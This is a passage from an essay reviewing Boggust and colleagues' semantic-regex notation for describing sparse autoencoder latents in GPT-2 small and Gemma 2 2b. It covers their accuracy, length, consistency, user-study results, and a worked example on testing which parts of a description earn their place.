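Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of prose label, one in the style of Bills and colleagues and one in the style of Paulo and colleagues. They used 100 latents per layer from one SAE for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2b, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge.

They describe the three formats as on par in accuracy. Formally, they tested whether semantic regexes were no more than 5% worse than prose. They report that this held in five of the 18 combinations of measure and SAE: all three SAEs for a measure based on generated text, and one SAE each for detection and a similar measure. In the other 13, the test didn't rule out that semantic regexes were more than 5% worse. The result is still impressive for a language that GPT-4o-mini had learned from a short definition and a few examples.

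| | Semantic regex | Prose, after Bills and colleagues | Prose, after Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Identical descriptions from different samples | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

Semantic regexes are much shorter than the labels from one prose method but only slightly shorter than those from the other, so the saving depends in large part on the prompt used for the prose. The 41 characters include brackets and component names, so the semantic regexes contain even less descriptive text than their length suggests. For one latent that fires on "54" as a year, time or other number, the prose label was 17 words long and the semantic regex was `[:symbol 54:]`.

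To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and described each one five times, using a different random sample of its activating passages each time. Counting identical strings exaggerates the difference between formats, because two 139-character sentences can mean the same thing but almost never match exactly. Two semantic regexes can also mean the same thing without matching, for instance when only one lists both "fruit" and "Fruit".

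Boggust and colleagues value identical descriptions because these help researchers find redundant latents. Two Gemma latents in different layers both received the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, though their prose labels differed. McCann treats shared labels as a loss of information. An identical description is useful if the latents fire on the same text, but it hides a difference if one fires only in newspapers and the other only on web pages.

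The notation also lets researchers count the parts of a description. Across 1,000 latents per layer, descriptions had more components in later layers, and fields became more common. Boggust and colleagues interpret this as a sign that later latents are more complex. The increase could partly reflect latents that the explainer described less well, since a list of unrelated examples also has many components. By contrast, PRISM's polysemanticity scores showed no consistent trend with depth.

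### Can people use the descriptions?

Boggust and colleagues also tested their language on 24 AI experts from their own institution. Each participant read a description of a latent, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the latent's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. This test is demanding because participants have to know where the latent stops firing as well as where it fires.

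Semantic regexes did at least as well as the longer prose labels on 9 of the 12 latents. If the two formats were equally good and there were no ties, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The study used only latents that both formats described accurately, so it can't show how people cope with latents that neither describes well.

One latent fires on forms of "expected to". Its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so a participant offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the latent strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not mention what the phrase indicates. In another case, the semantic regex `[:field days of the week:]` was too short and led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the latent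 only slightly. The prose label mentioned specific events, so participants wrote longer phrases and got stronger activations.

Boggust and colleagues write that semantic regexes "are not a solution" for polysemantic latents. Listing alternatives works for a simple mixture, such as a latent that fires on clothing and on the name Ernest. For a more tangled latent, GPT-4o-mini produced a long chain that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all under the context "syntax". The chain is grammatically valid, but a reader learns little from it. Boggust and colleagues suggest combining semantic regexes with methods such as PRISM that separate the activating passages first. Each cluster could then have its own semantic regex, although the clusters would still need checking.

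### What each added part has to earn

A long enough description can fit any set of examples. Suppose a latent fires equally often on 200 musical terms, and an explainer reads 20 passages with a different term in each. A list of the 20 terms has a recall of 1 on those passages but only 0.1 on new text. The label "musical terms" is shorter and should do far better on the other 180 terms.

Testing a description on new passages shows which of its parts are useful. In an invented example, a latent fires on 100 passages in a held-out sample, of which 50 contain citations, 30 are in Korean and 20 contain HTTP requests. It does not fire on 25 French passages in the same sample.

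| Description | Label recall | Label precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "academic citations" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "academic citations or Korean" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "academic citations, Korean or HTTP requests" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "medical citations, other citations, Korean or HTTP requests" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "academic citations, Korean, HTTP requests or French" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

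Including "Korean" and "HTTP requests" in the description improves the prediction. Splitting citations into medical and other citations makes the description longer without improving the prediction, and including "French" makes the prediction worse. A simple rule would be to remove one part at a time and keep only the parts whose removal lowers the description's score on new text.

The rule works only if the test can measure the improvement that a part is supposed to bring. An alternative should raise recall, so the test needs activating passages from the latent's whole range. A condition should raise precision, so the test needs passages that match the rest of the description but don't activate the latent. Detection with random negatives mainly picks up the benefit of alternatives, and tests on generated text mainly pick up the benefit of conditions, so a description with both kinds of part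 needs both tests.

One description in *SAGE* passes its tests but is still hard to use. For a latent in Qwen3-4b, it lists "amnesty" and a group of words that contain "mst" ("Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong"). It excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which also contain "mst". A reader can't tell from this whether "teamster" or "Armstead" would activate the latent. A simple rule based on how the model splits these words into tokens may explain the pattern, and stating it would make the description shorter and extend it to new words.

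If people are to use the description, they must be able to apply it correctly, even if a language model predicts well from it. The 27-latent study suggests that a judge can misapply a longer label, and the participant who read about anticipation made a similar mistake. The near-miss test could measure such mistakes directly by giving some participants the full description and others a version with one part missing. Judging by these two latents, a phrase about using the day of the week in a full sentence would probably be worth including, and the remark about anticipation would not.
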